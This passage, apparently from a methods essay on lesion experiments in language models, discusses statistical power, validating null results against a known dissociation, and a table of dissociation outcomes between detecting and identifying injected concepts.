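Adding more random lesions as controls does little to improve a weak test. As Rittmo and McIntosh explain, the spread of the controls limits how unusual a single case can look, and a larger control sample only makes the estimate of that spread more precise. A lesion that lowers a score by two standard deviations has about a 61% chance of counting as a deficit with 30 controls, and about 64% with an unlimited number.

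A team studying a model has better options than a team studying one patient. It can use more concepts, which reduces the part of the spread caused by measurement error. It can also remake each lesion many times and compare the averages of two groups of lesions.

A null result also means more if the same method has found a separation that is known to exist. The team could first look in its own model for Han and colleagues' separation of language from formal reasoning, using the same number of trials, doses and controls. If the method misses that separation, its failure to separate detection from identification is very little evidence that the two can't be separated. If the method finds the known separation but not the new one, the team should report the largest difference between the two deficits that is consistent with its data. "The effects on the two tasks differ by less than 0.2 standard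 deviations of signal" would be a useful finding, whereas "no significant difference" could mean only that the team used too few concepts.

### What each outcome allows

The first invented data set belongs in the fourth row of this table. The second data set seems to fit the second row at one dose, but it turns out to belong in the first row.

| Outcome | Conclusion allowed | Rival still alive | Next experiment |
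|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores fall together at every site and dose. | These lesions give no evidence of separate capacities. | Two mechanisms share the same components, or self-repair hides a difference. | Ablate single features or directions, freeze later layers that may compensate, and look for a separation already known to exist. |
| One-way dissociation: a lesion impairs one task and spares the other. | One task survives damage that the other doesn't. | Both use one resource and one task needs more of it, or identification depends on detection. | Add higher doses and weaker injections, check for a single curve, and search for the opposite lesion. |
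| Crossed pattern: each lesion leaves a different task better off. | The tasks don't simply share one resource that helps both. | One process helps one task and harms the other. | Add a condition that clearly lowers both scores. |
| Reversed association | At least two processes affect the scores. | Identification depends on detection, both sites serve both tasks in different proportions, or one process only affects how the model answers. | Remove each site completely, change the form of the answers, and remake the lesions with new concepts. |
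| Reversed association with separate sites, repeated in other models | In these models, each capacity depends on components that the other can largely do without. | The tasks share most of their earlier processing, or the result holds only for injected concept vectors. | Trace what the two sites have in common, and test other kinds of anomaly. |
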